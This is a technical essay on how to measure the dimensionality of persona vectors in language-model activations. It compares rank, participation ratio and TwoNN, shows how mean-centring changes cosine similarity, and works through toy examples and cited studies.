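# The intrinsic dimension of persona representations in language models: participation ratio, TwoNN and what they imply for editing behaviour

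## Background: how a persona becomes a point, and three meanings of dimension

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Human writing has many speakers, so a network that has learned to continue it can write in many voices. Developers then train the network further until it answers by default as a helpful assistant. A persona is any character, role or bundle of traits that a model expresses in its responses. Examples include the default Assistant, a pirate that a user asks the model to play, and an unintended tendency to flatter.

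A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it produces each token. On average, these differ between the answers it gives as a pirate and those it gives as a tax adviser. Researchers average the activations for each persona into a single vector, which they can treat as a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. A few hundred personas then form a cloud of points, the persona cloud. The points might spread out in hundreds of independent ways or only a handful, depending on the model, how researchers construct the points, and what they mean by "dimension".

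Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), which announced a paper by Chen and colleagues, described an automated way to find the direction in activation space for a trait, such as sycophancy, from a plain-language description of it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) then mapped 275 roles together and examined the overall shape of the resulting cloud of points. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), which asks what in a language model could count as an individual, interprets this result as meaning that persona space is rich enough to distinguish profiles and constrained enough to study.

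### The residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, carries one vector for each token of the text. This vector is the residual stream. It starts as a learned embedding of the token, and every layer adds something to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}}$$

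where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, the first added term comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and the second comes from a feed-forward network that works on each token separately. After the last layer the model turns the vector into probabilities for the next token.

The ambient dimension is the number of coordinates in the vector. It is 4,096 in Llama-3-8B, the example model in *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models* (2024). It is also 4,096 in Qwen3-235B, which has almost thirty times as many parameters and which Costa and Vicente (2026) examined layer by layer in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. A model's designers choose its ambient dimension, so it does not indicate how many dimensions the personas use.

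The individual coordinates have no special meaning either. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that, setting aside a normalisation step, rotating the whole residual stream along with the weight matrices that act on it would not change the model's behaviour. A sensible measure of dimension should therefore give the same answer whichever way the axes point, as all the measures discussed below do.

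The same texts produce a different cloud of points after each layer, and the clouds can differ a lot in dimension. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, tracked the intrinsic dimension of protein sequences through the layers of transformers that model proteins. In the largest one, it rose to about 32 within the first third of the network, then fell to between 5 and 7 for most of the remaining layers. Those numbers can't be assumed to hold for chat models, but they are a good reason to distrust any dimension quoted without a layer.

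### From a prompt to a vector

A role vector is the mean activation over many responses that the model gives in one role. The procedure of Lu and colleagues has become something of a template, and it goes like this:

1. Write several system prompts that tell the model to play the role. A system prompt is a standing instruction placed before the conversation. They used five per role, for roles from *consultant* to *ghost*.
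2. Ask the model many questions that different characters would answer differently, for example how it views people who take credit for others' work. They used the same 240 questions for every role, which makes 1,200 responses per role.
3. Keep only the responses that express the role. A second language model graded each response as fully in role, somewhat in role (the model still identifies as an AI but shows some of the role's attributes) or not in role.
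4. Record the residual stream at every token of the retained responses, at one chosen layer, and average.

*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) puts the averaging into a formula. In slightly simplified notation, the role vector for persona $p$ is

$$v_p = \frac{1}{|Q_p|}\sum_{q \in Q_p} \frac{1}{T_q}\sum_{t=1}^{T_q} h_{q,t}$$

where $Q_p$ is the set of responses, $T_q$ is the number of tokens in response $q$, and $h_{q,t}$ is the residual stream at its token $t$. The inner sum gives one vector per response and the outer sum one vector per role. Written this way, a long response counts no more than a short one.

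The grading step also affects the number of points, because Lu and colleagues averaged the fully and the somewhat in-role responses separately whenever at least ten were available. A role such as *robot* could therefore yield two vectors, and the 275 roles produced 377 to 463 vectors, depending on the model. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) applied the same method to the smaller model Olmo 3 7B, but used only fully in-role responses and required at least 50 of them per role.

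Other groups depart further from the template. Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, took the activation at only the last token of each response, averaged it over 40 questions for each of about 2,000 personas, and subtracted the activation that the same questions produce without a persona. Costa and Vicente gave the model a one-line description of each of 1,000 personas and recorded the activation at the final token of the prompt, so their vectors reflect how the model represents the description before it generates a response.

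A trait vector needs two sets of responses. Anthropic describes it as the difference in neural activity between responses that exhibit the trait and responses that do not:

$$t = \bar h_{\text{with trait}} - \bar h_{\text{without trait}}$$

Lu and colleagues built 240 of these. For each trait they used five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair demanding the trait and the other its opposite. A grader scored every response from 0 to 100 for the trait, and they kept a trait only if at least ten pairs of responses differed by 50 points or more. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets share, such as the subject of the questions, and leaves what differs between them, such as rudeness versus politeness.

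So a role vector is a location, while a trait vector is a displacement from one location to another. Xu and colleagues subtract the same neutral average from every persona, which shifts the whole cloud without changing its shape. Each trait vector has its own opposite subtracted from it, which does change the shape. There is therefore no reason to expect a cloud of roles and a cloud of traits from the same model to have the same dimension.

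### What counts as one point

The recipe compresses a lot of data. With 275 roles and 1,200 responses per role, one could plot 275 role means, up to 330,000 responses, or about 100 million tokens (at 300 tokens per response). These three clouds of persona activations need not have the same dimension, even though they come from the same model at the same layer.

The reason is a standard identity. If $C_{\text{between}}$ is the covariance of the true role averages (the table of how their coordinates vary together) and $C_{\text{within}}$ is the average covariance of the responses inside a role, then, for independent responses and $m$ of them per role,

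$$C_{\text{responses}} = C_{\text{between}} + C_{\text{within}}, \qquad C_{\text{role means}} = C_{\text{between}} + \tfrac{1}{m}\,C_{\text{within}}$$

Averaging keeps the differences between roles and shrinks the variation within them. Almost none of the within-role variation remains at $m = 1{,}200$, but a tenth of it remains at $m = 10$, the minimum that Lu and colleagues accepted, and can be mistaken for extra persona dimensions. Using single tokens adds another source of variation, since a comma and a noun in the same sentence have quite different activations.

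The response cloud often has a higher dimension than the cloud of role means, but it can also have a lower one. If the role means lie on a straight line and the responses of each role scatter in fifty directions, the role means have one dimension and the responses have about fifty. The response cloud can have the lower dimension if the role means vary equally in ten directions, with variance 1 in each, and the responses within a role vary in just one of those directions, with variance 100. That direction then carries 101 parts in 110, or 92%, of the response cloud's variance, so the cloud looks like a line.

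Lu and colleagues provide some evidence of how large the gap is in practice. They took 18,777 responses that their three models gave as the ordinary Assistant to real users' questions, and measured how much of the variation lay along the directions they had found from role means. The share was between 19.4% and 33.6%. They suggest that the rest probably has to do with the content and syntax of the responses. This comparison is indirect, because the responses came from the Assistant and not from the 275 roles, but it makes it hard to treat a dimension measured on role means as the dimension of the model's activations in general.

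### Rank, linear effective dimension and intrinsic dimension

Most of the measurements start from principal component analysis (PCA). PCA subtracts the average of the cloud from every point, then finds the direction along which the points vary most. Each later direction is the one along which they vary most at right angles to all the earlier ones. Each direction is a principal component, and the variance along it is an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ of the covariance matrix. In Lu and colleagues' role cloud, the first component has characters such as *bard* and *ghost* towards one end and *reviewer* and *consultant* towards the other.

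The rank of the cloud is the number of nonzero eigenvalues, or the dimension of the smallest flat space through the origin that contains all the centred points. For $n$ points it is at most $n-1$, because centred vectors add up to zero, so the others determine the last one. With 275 role vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the rank can't exceed 274, whatever the model. Noise in real data pushes the points off any smaller flat space, so the rank will nearly always equal this maximum, which is set by the number of roles the experimenter chose.

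The linear effective dimension instead measures how many straight directions carry the variance. One version is the variance-threshold count, the smallest number of components whose eigenvalues add up to a stated share of the total. Lu and colleagues needed between 4 and 19 components to reach 70% of the variance. Another version is the participation ratio, which combines all the eigenvalues into one number without a threshold.

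Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface that the cloud follows, which may be curved. Valeriani and colleagues define it as the minimum number of coordinates that specify a data point approximately without loss of information. They estimate it with TwoNN, which uses only each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours.

Terminology varies between fields. Neuroscientists often use the term "embedding dimension", which has at least two meanings. In *Statistical physics, Bayesian inference and neural information processing* (2023), it is the dimension of the smallest flat space that fully contains the surface, which is the rank. In *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021) use it for the number of straight dimensions that capture a given fraction of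 the structured activity, commonly 80% of the variance. This is a linear effective dimension.

A circle shows all three at work. Pick two perpendicular unit vectors $u$ and $v$ in a space of 4,096 dimensions and a centre $c$, and draw

$$x(\theta) = c + r\,(\cos\theta\; u + \sin\theta\; v)$$

After centring, points spread evenly round the circle have variance $r^2/2$ along $u$, the same along $v$, and none in the other 4,094 directions. The rank is 2, and so is the linear effective dimension, because each direction carries half the variance. The intrinsic dimension is 1, because the angle $\theta$ is enough to locate any point.

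A circle bent out of its plane still has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but it spans more than two linear dimensions. Jazayeri and Ostojic describe a biological example, the cells in a mouse's thalamus that track which way its head is pointing. The cells' joint activity forms a ring with an intrinsic dimension of 1, but the ring is twisted and spans far more than one linear dimension. In principle, a curve can span any number of linear dimensions. A closed curve with coordinates $\cos\theta, \sin\theta, \cos 2\theta, \sin 2\theta, \ldots, \cos 2048\theta, \sin 2048\theta$ varies equally in all 4,096 directions, but one angle still describes it. Xu and colleagues argue that persona clouds are curved too. If they are right, a linear count could overstate how many independent quantities distinguish one persona from another.

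A linear measure can also underestimate intrinsic dimension. A flat strip 100 units long and 1 unit wide has an intrinsic dimension of 2, but its length accounts for 99.99% of the variance, so a linear effective measure gives about 1. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024) found a similar result in language-model activations, where the participation ratio for coherent text was lower than the TwoNN estimate. The paper treats this as a contradiction, arguing that intrinsic dimension can't exceed linear dimension, but that limit applies to rank and not to measures that weight directions by their variance, such as the participation ratio. The participation ratio and TwoNN can even move in opposite directions. In a speech-recognition model listening to clean audio, *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026) found that the participation ratio fell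 from 57 to 37 between layer 15 and the final layer, 17, while TwoNN rose from 9.0 to 12.3.

Noise affects the three quantities differently. Suppose 300 points lie on a circle of radius 1, and each of their 4,096 coordinates has a random error of typical size 0.001. The rank jumps from 2 to 299. The linear effective dimension barely changes, since the noise makes up about 0.4% of the total variance. But neighbouring points on the circle are only about 0.02 apart, while the noise alone separates two points by about 0.09, so an estimator based on nearest neighbours will mostly measure the noise and give a dimension well above 1. Jazayeri and Ostojic warn that most methods appear to overestimate both kinds of dimension on noisy data.

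The claims about the circle above assume that $c$ has been subtracted. If $c$ is left in and does not lie in the plane of the circle, the points span three directions. If $c$ is also ten times as long as the radius, 99% of the points' mean squared length lies along the direction of $c$, which all the points share.

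## Cosine similarity before and after subtracting the mean

Researchers usually compare two persona vectors by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(v_i, v_j) = \frac{v_i \cdot v_j}{\|v_i\|\,\|v_j\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors, whatever their lengths. It depends on the angle between them measured at the origin of activation space, and the persona cloud may be far from there. Points on a small circle far from the origin all lie in nearly the same direction from it, and role vectors often do too.

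### Why raw cosines crowd near 1

Write each of $n$ role vectors as the average of the persona cloud plus a deviation:

$$v_i = m + d_i, \qquad m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i = 0$$

The shared mean $m$ holds whatever the roles have in common, for instance that the model is answering the same 240 questions in English. Mean-centring subtracts $m$ and leaves $d_i$. The raw cosine is therefore the cosine between $m + d_i$ and $m + d_j$, and the centred cosine is the cosine between $d_i$ and $d_j$. Expanding the dot product of the raw vectors gives

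$$v_i \cdot v_j = \|m\|^2 + m\cdot d_i + m \cdot d_j + d_i \cdot d_j$$

Only the last term compares one role with the other. Suppose, to keep the algebra short, that the deviations are all at right angles to $m$ and all have the same length, which is $r$ times the length of $m$. If $c$ is the centred cosine of two roles, then

$$\text{raw cosine} = \frac{1 + r^2 c}{1 + r^2}$$

With $r = 0.1$, the raw cosine is 1 for identical roles and 0.980 for exact opposites, so the values for all pairs of roles lie within a range of 0.02.

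An example with four imaginary roles in three dimensions shows what can go wrong. The roles have mean $m = (10, 0, 0)$, and their deviations from it are A = (0, 2, 0), B = (0, −2, 0), C = (0, 0, 1) and D = (0, 0, −1).

| Pair | Raw cosine | Centred cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.923 | −1 | 4.00 |
| A and C | 0.976 | 0 | 2.24 |
| C and D | 0.980 | −1 | 2.00 |

A and B are opposites, and so are C and D, but the raw cosines make all four roles look nearly the same. They also rank the pairs in the wrong order, because C and D have the highest raw cosine of any pair, higher than A and C, which are unrelated.

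The last column explains the order. When $m$ is much longer than the deviations,

$$1 - \text{raw cosine} \approx \frac{\|d_i^{\perp} - d_j^{\perp}\|^2}{2\,\|m\|^2}$$

where $\perp$ marks the part of a deviation at right angles to $m$. For A and C this gives 5/200, or 0.025. So the raw cosine is a compressed measure of how far apart two roles are. The centred cosine measures whether they depart from the average in the same direction, and how far they depart makes no difference to it. Both are legitimate things to want to know. The raw cosine does have a blind spot, though, since differences along $m$ hardly affect it. Two more roles with deviations (2, 0, 0) and (−2, 0, 0) would have a raw cosine of exactly 1 and a centred cosine of −1.

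One number indicates how bad the crowding is. The mean-length ratio $R$ is the length of $m$ divided by the average length of the vectors. If the vectors all have the same length, their average raw cosine over distinct pairs is

$$\frac{nR^2 - 1}{n-1}$$

which is close to $R^2$ for a large cast. $R$ is 1 if all the vectors are identical and about $1/\sqrt{n}$ if they point in random directions. In the toy cast it is 0.988.

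This crowding is usually called anisotropy, but the same word also describes a cloud that varies far more in some directions than in others. Subtracting the mean completely removes a common direction but does not change how elongated the cloud is.

Cosines that are all close to 1 can still rank pairs well. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) measured an average raw cosine of 0.984 between sentence vectors from RoBERTa, an older transformer that encodes text, yet the ranking of those cosines had a correlation of 0.65 with reference scores for sentence similarity. Vectors from Mamba-130M, a recurrent model, had an average cosine of 0.9999, so the deviations were only about 1% as long as the mean, and the correlation was 0.32. A different way of averaging Mamba's outputs lowered the average cosine to 0.997 but also lowered the correlation to 0.24. A high average cosine is therefore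 a reason to check the mean, but it does not show how much information the cosines contain.

### Base and instruct versions of one model

The most relevant test for personas is in an appendix by Lu and colleagues, who compared role vectors from two versions of Gemma 2 27B. The base version was trained only to continue text, and Google trained the instruct version further to act as an assistant. Lu and colleagues ran the instruct model's role-play responses through the base model and computed role vectors for both models. The two vectors for each role had a cosine above 0.99. The top three principal components matched less closely, with cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83.

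Lu and colleagues describe both results as near-identity. They do not state whether they subtracted the mean before computing the role cosines, but the figures look like raw cosines. If so, 0.99 is weak evidence that a role's deviation from the mean is similar in the two models. By the formula above, if the deviations are a tenth as long as the mean, a role's deviations in the base and instruct models could be at right angles and the raw cosine would still be 0.990. If they are 7% as long, they could point in opposite directions and the raw cosine would still be about 0.99. Cosines between different roles in the two models are missing. If the base model's *pirate* also has a cosine of about 0.98 with the instruct model's *accountant*, then most of the 0.99 comes from the mean.

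Principal components are directions of variation around the mean, so the mean can't inflate their cosines. A cosine of 0.83 corresponds to an angle of about 34 degrees, compared with 8 degrees for 0.99. A cosine of 0.83 is still strong agreement, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. It may also understate the match, because if two components have nearly equal variance, a small change in the data can rotate them within the plane they span, lowering both cosines without changing the plane.

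So the main axes of the role cloud do seem to exist before post-training, but the two clouds are less alike than 0.99 suggests. Even after centring, the comparison is limited because both models processed the same text. The experiment compares how they represent a pirate's answers but doesn't test what the base model would write if someone asked it to be a pirate.

### When centring helps, hurts or does nothing

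*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) tests whether demographic groups with similar vectors in Mistral-7B also give similar answers in Pew surveys. Robbani gave the model short descriptions of 169 groups, such as Democrats aged 30 to 49, and recorded the residual stream at the last token. The groups fell into six types, such as age with party or race with religion. He then correlated the cosine distances between vectors with the distances between the groups' real answer distributions, which served as an external standard.

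The mean-length ratio was 0.950. The formula for equal lengths then predicts an average raw cosine of about 0.90, and the median cosine Robbani found at layer 17 was indeed 0.90. This is what centring did to the correlation with the surveys at that layer:

| Pairs compared | Raw | Centred |
|---|---|---|
| All types pooled | 0.185 | 0.301 |
| Age × party | 0.455 | 0.375 |
| Education × income | 0.490 | 0.454 |
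| Race × religion | 0.072 | 0.033 |

Subtracting the mean raised the pooled correlation by a factor of 1.6 (Robbani writes that it doubled), with increases at all 32 layers. But it lowered the correlation within each of the three types he tested. He attributes the pooled gain to differences in scale between types and decided against subtracting the mean.

The algebra suggests two reasons why centring might do harm here. First, he subtracted one grand mean from all 169 groups, but each type has its own prompt wording and probably its own centre. Groups of the same type therefore still share the offset between that centre and the grand mean, so their cosines are only partly centred. Second, the survey measure is a distance. Raw cosines approximate distances when the mean is long, whereas centred cosines discard how far a group is from the average. A group with middling opinions has a short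 deviation, so noise can easily change its direction and therefore its centred cosines. There is no direct evidence for either explanation, but subtracting a separate mean for each type would be an easy test of the first.

Centring helped in *From Associations to Activations* (2026), which compares the word associations that language models produce with similarities between their hidden states. Averaged over models and prompts, the variance explained by its baseline regression rose from 0.493 with raw cosines to 0.569 with centred ones. Centring had a proportionally larger effect on how much behavioural data added to the baseline. Adding data from a forced-choice task raised the explained variance by 0.022 with centring and by 0.004 without it.

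Subtracting the mean made almost no difference in a study of 385 personality traits. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) prompted Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct to act out both ends of scales such as cowardly to brave, and took the difference between the two ends as the trait vector. The similarities between these vectors correlated at 0.7647 with the similarities in millions of human ratings of fictional characters. Subtracting the average trait vector changed the correlation to 0.7645.

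The subtraction that makes a trait vector had already removed the shared mean. With average activations $m + d_A$ and $m + d_B$ at the two ends,

$$(m + d_B) - (m + d_A) = d_B - d_A$$

and $m$ cancels, however long it is. The average of the 385 differences was only 6.8% as long as a typical trait vector. Vectors pointing in random directions would give about 5.1%. The average cosine between traits was 0.003, so there was no common direction left to remove. The cloud was still anisotropic in the other sense, since two principal components held 59% of its variance.

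Centring difference vectors a second time can be a mistake. As Geng and colleagues note, the direction of a trait scale is arbitrary, so warm–cold could as well be cold–warm. Reversing a scale flips its vector and changes the average of the set, so the centred cosines depend on which end the researcher listed first. This hardly matters when the average vector is as short as theirs, but it could matter a lot for a list of traits that all run from good behaviour to bad.

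The Assistant Axis is also a difference vector, pointing from the average role to the default Assistant. Lu and colleagues compared it with their 240 trait vectors in raw activation space. This is fine because taking differences has already removed the shared mean from both the axis and the trait vectors.

Pearson correlation across coordinates, which is easy to confuse with mean-centring, subtracts from each vector the average of that vector's own coordinates. That average is a single number, and subtracting it leaves the cast's shared mean almost unchanged. In the toy cast, the Pearson correlation between A and B is 0.94, although they are opposites. Geng and colleagues used Pearson correlation for their main results and got the same answer with cosines.

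### What centring forces, and what it deletes

Centring also creates patterns of its own. The deviations add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero too, and expanding it gives

$$\sum_{i \neq j} d_i \cdot d_j = -\sum_i \|d_i\|^2$$

If the deviations have equal lengths, the average centred cosine is therefore exactly $-1/(n-1)$, whatever the roles are. That is −0.0036 for 275 roles, −0.05 for 21 and −1/3 for the toy cast. With only two roles it is −1, because centring any two personas on their own average makes them exact opposites. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves this identity and therefore withdraws evidence from an earlier report by the same authors, which had taken an average cosine near $-1/(n-1)$ as a sign that a model had learned to space its vectors evenly. The paper recommends looking at the spread of the cosines around their average instead.

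The same objection applies to *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), which grouped activations of the small model Pythia-160m into clusters and compared the cluster centres. The centres' average cosine was 0.362 before centring and 0.002 after. The drop shows that the activations had a common direction. The paper also describes the second figure as consistent with centres spread evenly in all directions, but an elongated cloud of centres would have given nearly the same average.

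Centred cosines also depend on which roles are in the cast. Removing B from the toy cast moves the mean to (10, 0.67, 0). The centred cosine of A and C then falls from 0 to −0.55, and that of C and D rises from −1 to −0.38, although those three roles are unchanged. In Lu and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4 helped to write the list of roles, and a role that yielded two vectors counts twice in the average. A list with more villains would have a different mean, and so different centred cosines for every pair. Centred cosines from two studies are comparable only if both studies use the same cast, or at least subtract the same reference mean.

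Subtracting a single mean may not be enough when the data have several centres. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) compares average embeddings from a population of agents at successive times. Centring lowered the cosine between neighbouring times from about 0.96 to between 0.36 and 0.39. Some similarity remained even between distant times, and the paper suggests that April and May may have had slightly different centres. Robbani's six types probably pose the same problem.

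The mean can carry information. In Lu and colleagues' work it represents average role-play, and the Assistant Axis starts from it. Suppose that fine-tuning shifts every role by the same vector, say towards flattery. If a researcher then centres each model on its own mean, the shift vanishes and each role's centred cosine between the old and new models equals 1, even though the new model would flatter in every role. Anyone who centres two models separately should also report the difference between their means.

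Brain researchers have faced this choice for longer. *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses* (Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues, 2013) explains that researchers commonly subtract each brain location's average response to all conditions, often separately for each scanning run, before correlating conditions. This is also called "cocktail blank normalization".

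### Can normalisation repair comparisons between models?

Cosines can't be computed between vectors with different numbers of coordinates, so to compare models whose vectors differ in this way, researchers compute a table of pairwise cosines within each model and correlate the tables. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, did this for 21 emotions in twelve models. The tables for the instruct versions of five model families correlated with one another at 0.74 to 0.92. The table for the base version of Gemma-3 1B correlated at only about 0.2 with all the others, including the one for its own instruct version.

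In that model, the activations for twenty unrelated neutral sentences had an average cosine of 0.997. Jeong first tried to correct for this by shifting and rescaling each model's table of cosines, then showed that the correction can't work. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the entries, which shifting and positive rescaling preserve. Pearson correlation is also unchanged by both. He advises reporting the anisotropy and distrusting comparisons where it exceeds about 0.95.

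The proof is right, but it covers only operations on the finished table. Mean-centring changes the vectors before the cosines are computed, and its effect on the table is not linear. In the toy cast, it turns 0.923 and 0.980 into −1 but 0.976 into 0, which no linear formula can do. The rank correlation between the raw and centred tables for the four roles is exactly 0, and the Pearson correlation is 0.57. Jeong notes this exception and mentions removing dominant directions from the vectors as a possible fix.

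Jeong calls his cosines raw because he did not normalise the table, but his pipeline had already centred the emotion vectors by subtracting the average of the 21 emotions from each one. The figure of 0.997 describes other activations, before any subtraction, so it can't by itself explain the low correlations. Jeong suggests that noise dominates the table for Gemma-3 1B base. Yet its cosines had a standard deviation of 0.333, the largest of the twelve models, and random noise spread over all 1,152 coordinates would give about 0.03. A few directions probably dominate the centred vectors. These could still be noise, and Jeong notes that the model is numerically unstable in its later layers at the precision he used. Removing the strongest directions and recomputing the table would help to settle the question.

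For each model, Jeong picked the layer with the lowest average cosine between centred emotion vectors because he reasoned that the emotions are furthest apart there. This average can't go below −0.05 for 21 vectors, and by the identity from the previous section it equals −0.05 whenever the vectors have equal lengths. His rule therefore favours layers where the emotion vectors have similar lengths, which are not necessarily the layers where the emotions are easiest to tell apart.

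### Outlier coordinates, whitening and the older embedding literature

Most of these problems were already known from word and sentence embeddings. Wagh and Singh credit Ethayarajh (2019) with characterising how BERT and GPT-2 representations occupy a narrow cone. A year earlier, Mu and Viswanath proposed a remedy, "All-but-the-Top", which subtracts the mean and then removes the few directions with the most variance. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) likens subtracting the mean alone to this method. It reports an average cosine of 0.518 between unembedding vectors, which a model uses to score each possible next token, and their mean.

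A single large coordinate can give otherwise unrelated vectors a common direction. Suppose one of 4,096 coordinates is always 100 and the others are random with a typical size of 1. Two such vectors then have a cosine of about 0.71. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) cites Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), who found that a few coordinates dominate similarity measures while contributing little to behaviour. For this reason, the paper subtracts the mean from the data before computing any metrics.

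Centring removes an outlier coordinate only if it is constant across personas. If its standard deviation is 20 and that of every other coordinate is 0.1, it still accounts for 91% of the variance after centring and dominates the centred cosines. Adler and colleagues found that leaving out such coordinates improved their predictions further.

Whitening goes further still. It rescales the centred cloud so that every principal component has variance 1:

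$$z_i = \Lambda^{-1/2}\, U^{\top} d_i$$

Here the columns of $U$ are the principal components with nonzero variance and $\Lambda$ holds their variances. No direction can dominate the cosines between the $z_i$. But for a persona cloud this is usually a disaster. A few hundred noisy role vectors in several thousand dimensions have the maximum rank, $n - 1$, and in that case the dot products of the whitened vectors are

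$$z_i \cdot z_j = \begin{cases} n-1 & \text{if } i = j \\ -1 & \text{if } i \neq j \end{cases}$$

If the role vectors are whitened using variances computed from the same $n$ roles, every pair has a cosine of exactly $-1/(n-1)$, so a pirate is as similar to a buccaneer as to a tax adviser. Whitening is only informative if the variances come from a separate and much larger set of activations, such as thousands of ordinary responses. The cosine then compares two personas relative to the ordinary variation in the model's activations.

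Removing even one direction can delete what a persona study is meant to find. When Geng and colleagues removed the first principal component from their trait vectors, the correlation with human ratings dropped from 0.765 to 0.614. Applied to Lu and colleagues' role cloud, All-but-the-Top would remove the component that separates Assistant-like roles from the rest.

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024), by Steck and colleagues, raises a more basic objection. Some models learn embeddings only through dot products between two sets of vectors, for example users and films. Stretching a coordinate in one set and shrinking it by the same factor in the other leaves every prediction unchanged but alters the cosines within each set. For example, the film vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, and tripling the first coordinate of both raises it to 0.8. *In Defense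 of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that this freedom to rescale disappears if training fixes the length of every vector, in which case cosine similarity is equivalent to ordinary distance.

Without normalisation steps, one could stretch a transformer's residual stream and compensate in the weights that read from it, as in the film example. Normalisation rules out most such stretching, so the cosines of a trained transformer are not arbitrary in this sense. However, cosine similarity still weights all directions equally, even though the layers that read the stream may weight them differently.

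### Which cosine answers which question

A cosine between personas is hard to interpret without the mean-length ratio and a description of the cast. Given those, the right comparison depends on the question:

| Question | What to compute |
|---|---|
| How far apart are two personas in one model? | The distance between their role vectors. Raw cosines rank pairs in roughly the same order if the mean is long. |
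| Do two personas depart from the average persona in the same way? | The centred cosine, with a fixed cast |
| Do two traits change the activations in the same direction? | The cosine between the two difference vectors, with no further centring |
| Did training move all the personas together? | The difference between the means before and after |
| Did training rearrange the personas? | Centred cosines for the same role before and after, each model centred on its own mean, compared with those for mismatched roles |
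| Do two unrelated models arrange personas alike? | The correlation between their tables of centred cosines |

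## Theory of the participation ratio

Cosines compare personas two at a time. The participation ratio (PR) reduces the whole centred cloud to one number, a count of the straight directions that carry its variance. If $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \ldots$ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the centred cloud, then

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

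where $p_i$ is the share of the variance along component $i$. If $k$ directions each have variance $c$ and the others have none, this gives $(kc)^2/(kc^2) = k$. If one direction has all the variance, it gives 1. The toy cast from the previous section has variances of 2 and 0.5, so its PR is $2.5^2/4.25$, or 1.47.

Squaring the shares makes large ones count far more than small ones, so the PR can be far below the rank. It can never exceed the rank. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial on how brain areas transmit signals to each other, describes a channel that formally has ten dimensions but an effective dimension close to two.

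The formula comes from physics, where it measures how localised a wave or vibration is. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) uses it for simulated neurons because it avoids an arbitrary variance threshold. Papers on language models often cite *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement* (Gao, Trautmann and colleagues, 2017) for the measure, although neuroscientists had been using it for several years by then.

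Gao and colleagues wanted to explain why recordings from hundreds of neurons usually have only a few dimensions. A monkey's reach lasts about 600 milliseconds, and the joint activity of its neurons can't change direction instantly, so it can cover only a few dimensions in that time. They proved an upper bound on the dimension that depends on the task and on how smoothly the activity varies with it. If that bound is low, recording more neurons during the same simple task will still give a low dimension. Their theorem doesn't cover language models, but similar roles answering similar questions could likewise produce a low PR in a model capable of much more variety.

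### Computing it from inner products

With 275 roles in 4,096 dimensions, the covariance matrix has almost 17 million entries. It is easier to work with the 275-by-275 matrix of inner products between centred role vectors, $G_{ij} = d_i \cdot d_j$. This has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the covariance matrix, multiplied by $n$, and the factor cancels in the ratio. The eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, and their squares add up to the sum of all its squared entries. Therefore

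$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i G_{ii}\right)^2}{\sum_{i,j} G_{ij}^2}$$

and there is no need to compute any eigenvalues. Costa and Vicente used this form for their 1,000 personas. In the toy cast the diagonal entries are 4, 4, 1 and 1, and the squares of all sixteen entries add up to 68, which gives 100/68, or 1.47 again.

This form also connects the PR to centred cosines. If all the deviations have the same length,

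$$\text{PR} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\overline{c^2}}$$

where $\overline{c^2}$ is the average squared centred cosine over distinct pairs. For 275 roles with an average squared cosine of 0.1, the PR is 9.7.

Without centring, the mean can dominate the PR and hide how the vectors vary. In the toy cast, the mean adds a third eigenvalue of 100 to the 2 and 0.5, and the PR falls to 1.05. For vectors of equal length, the uncentred PR can't exceed $1/R^4$, where $R$ is the mean-length ratio. Robbani's 169 demographic groups had a ratio of 0.950, so their uncentred PR would be at most about 1.23, however varied the groups were. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which measures the diversity of language models' answers, reports a milder effect. Without centring, the gains in diversity over a baseline remained, but the absolute values were smaller because the mean direction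 dominated.

Subtracting each persona's own average across coordinates, as Pearson correlation does, cannot replace mean-centring, because the two generally give different PRs (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*). For the toy cast, subtracting each persona's own average gives a PR of 1.04.

### What the participation ratio cannot register

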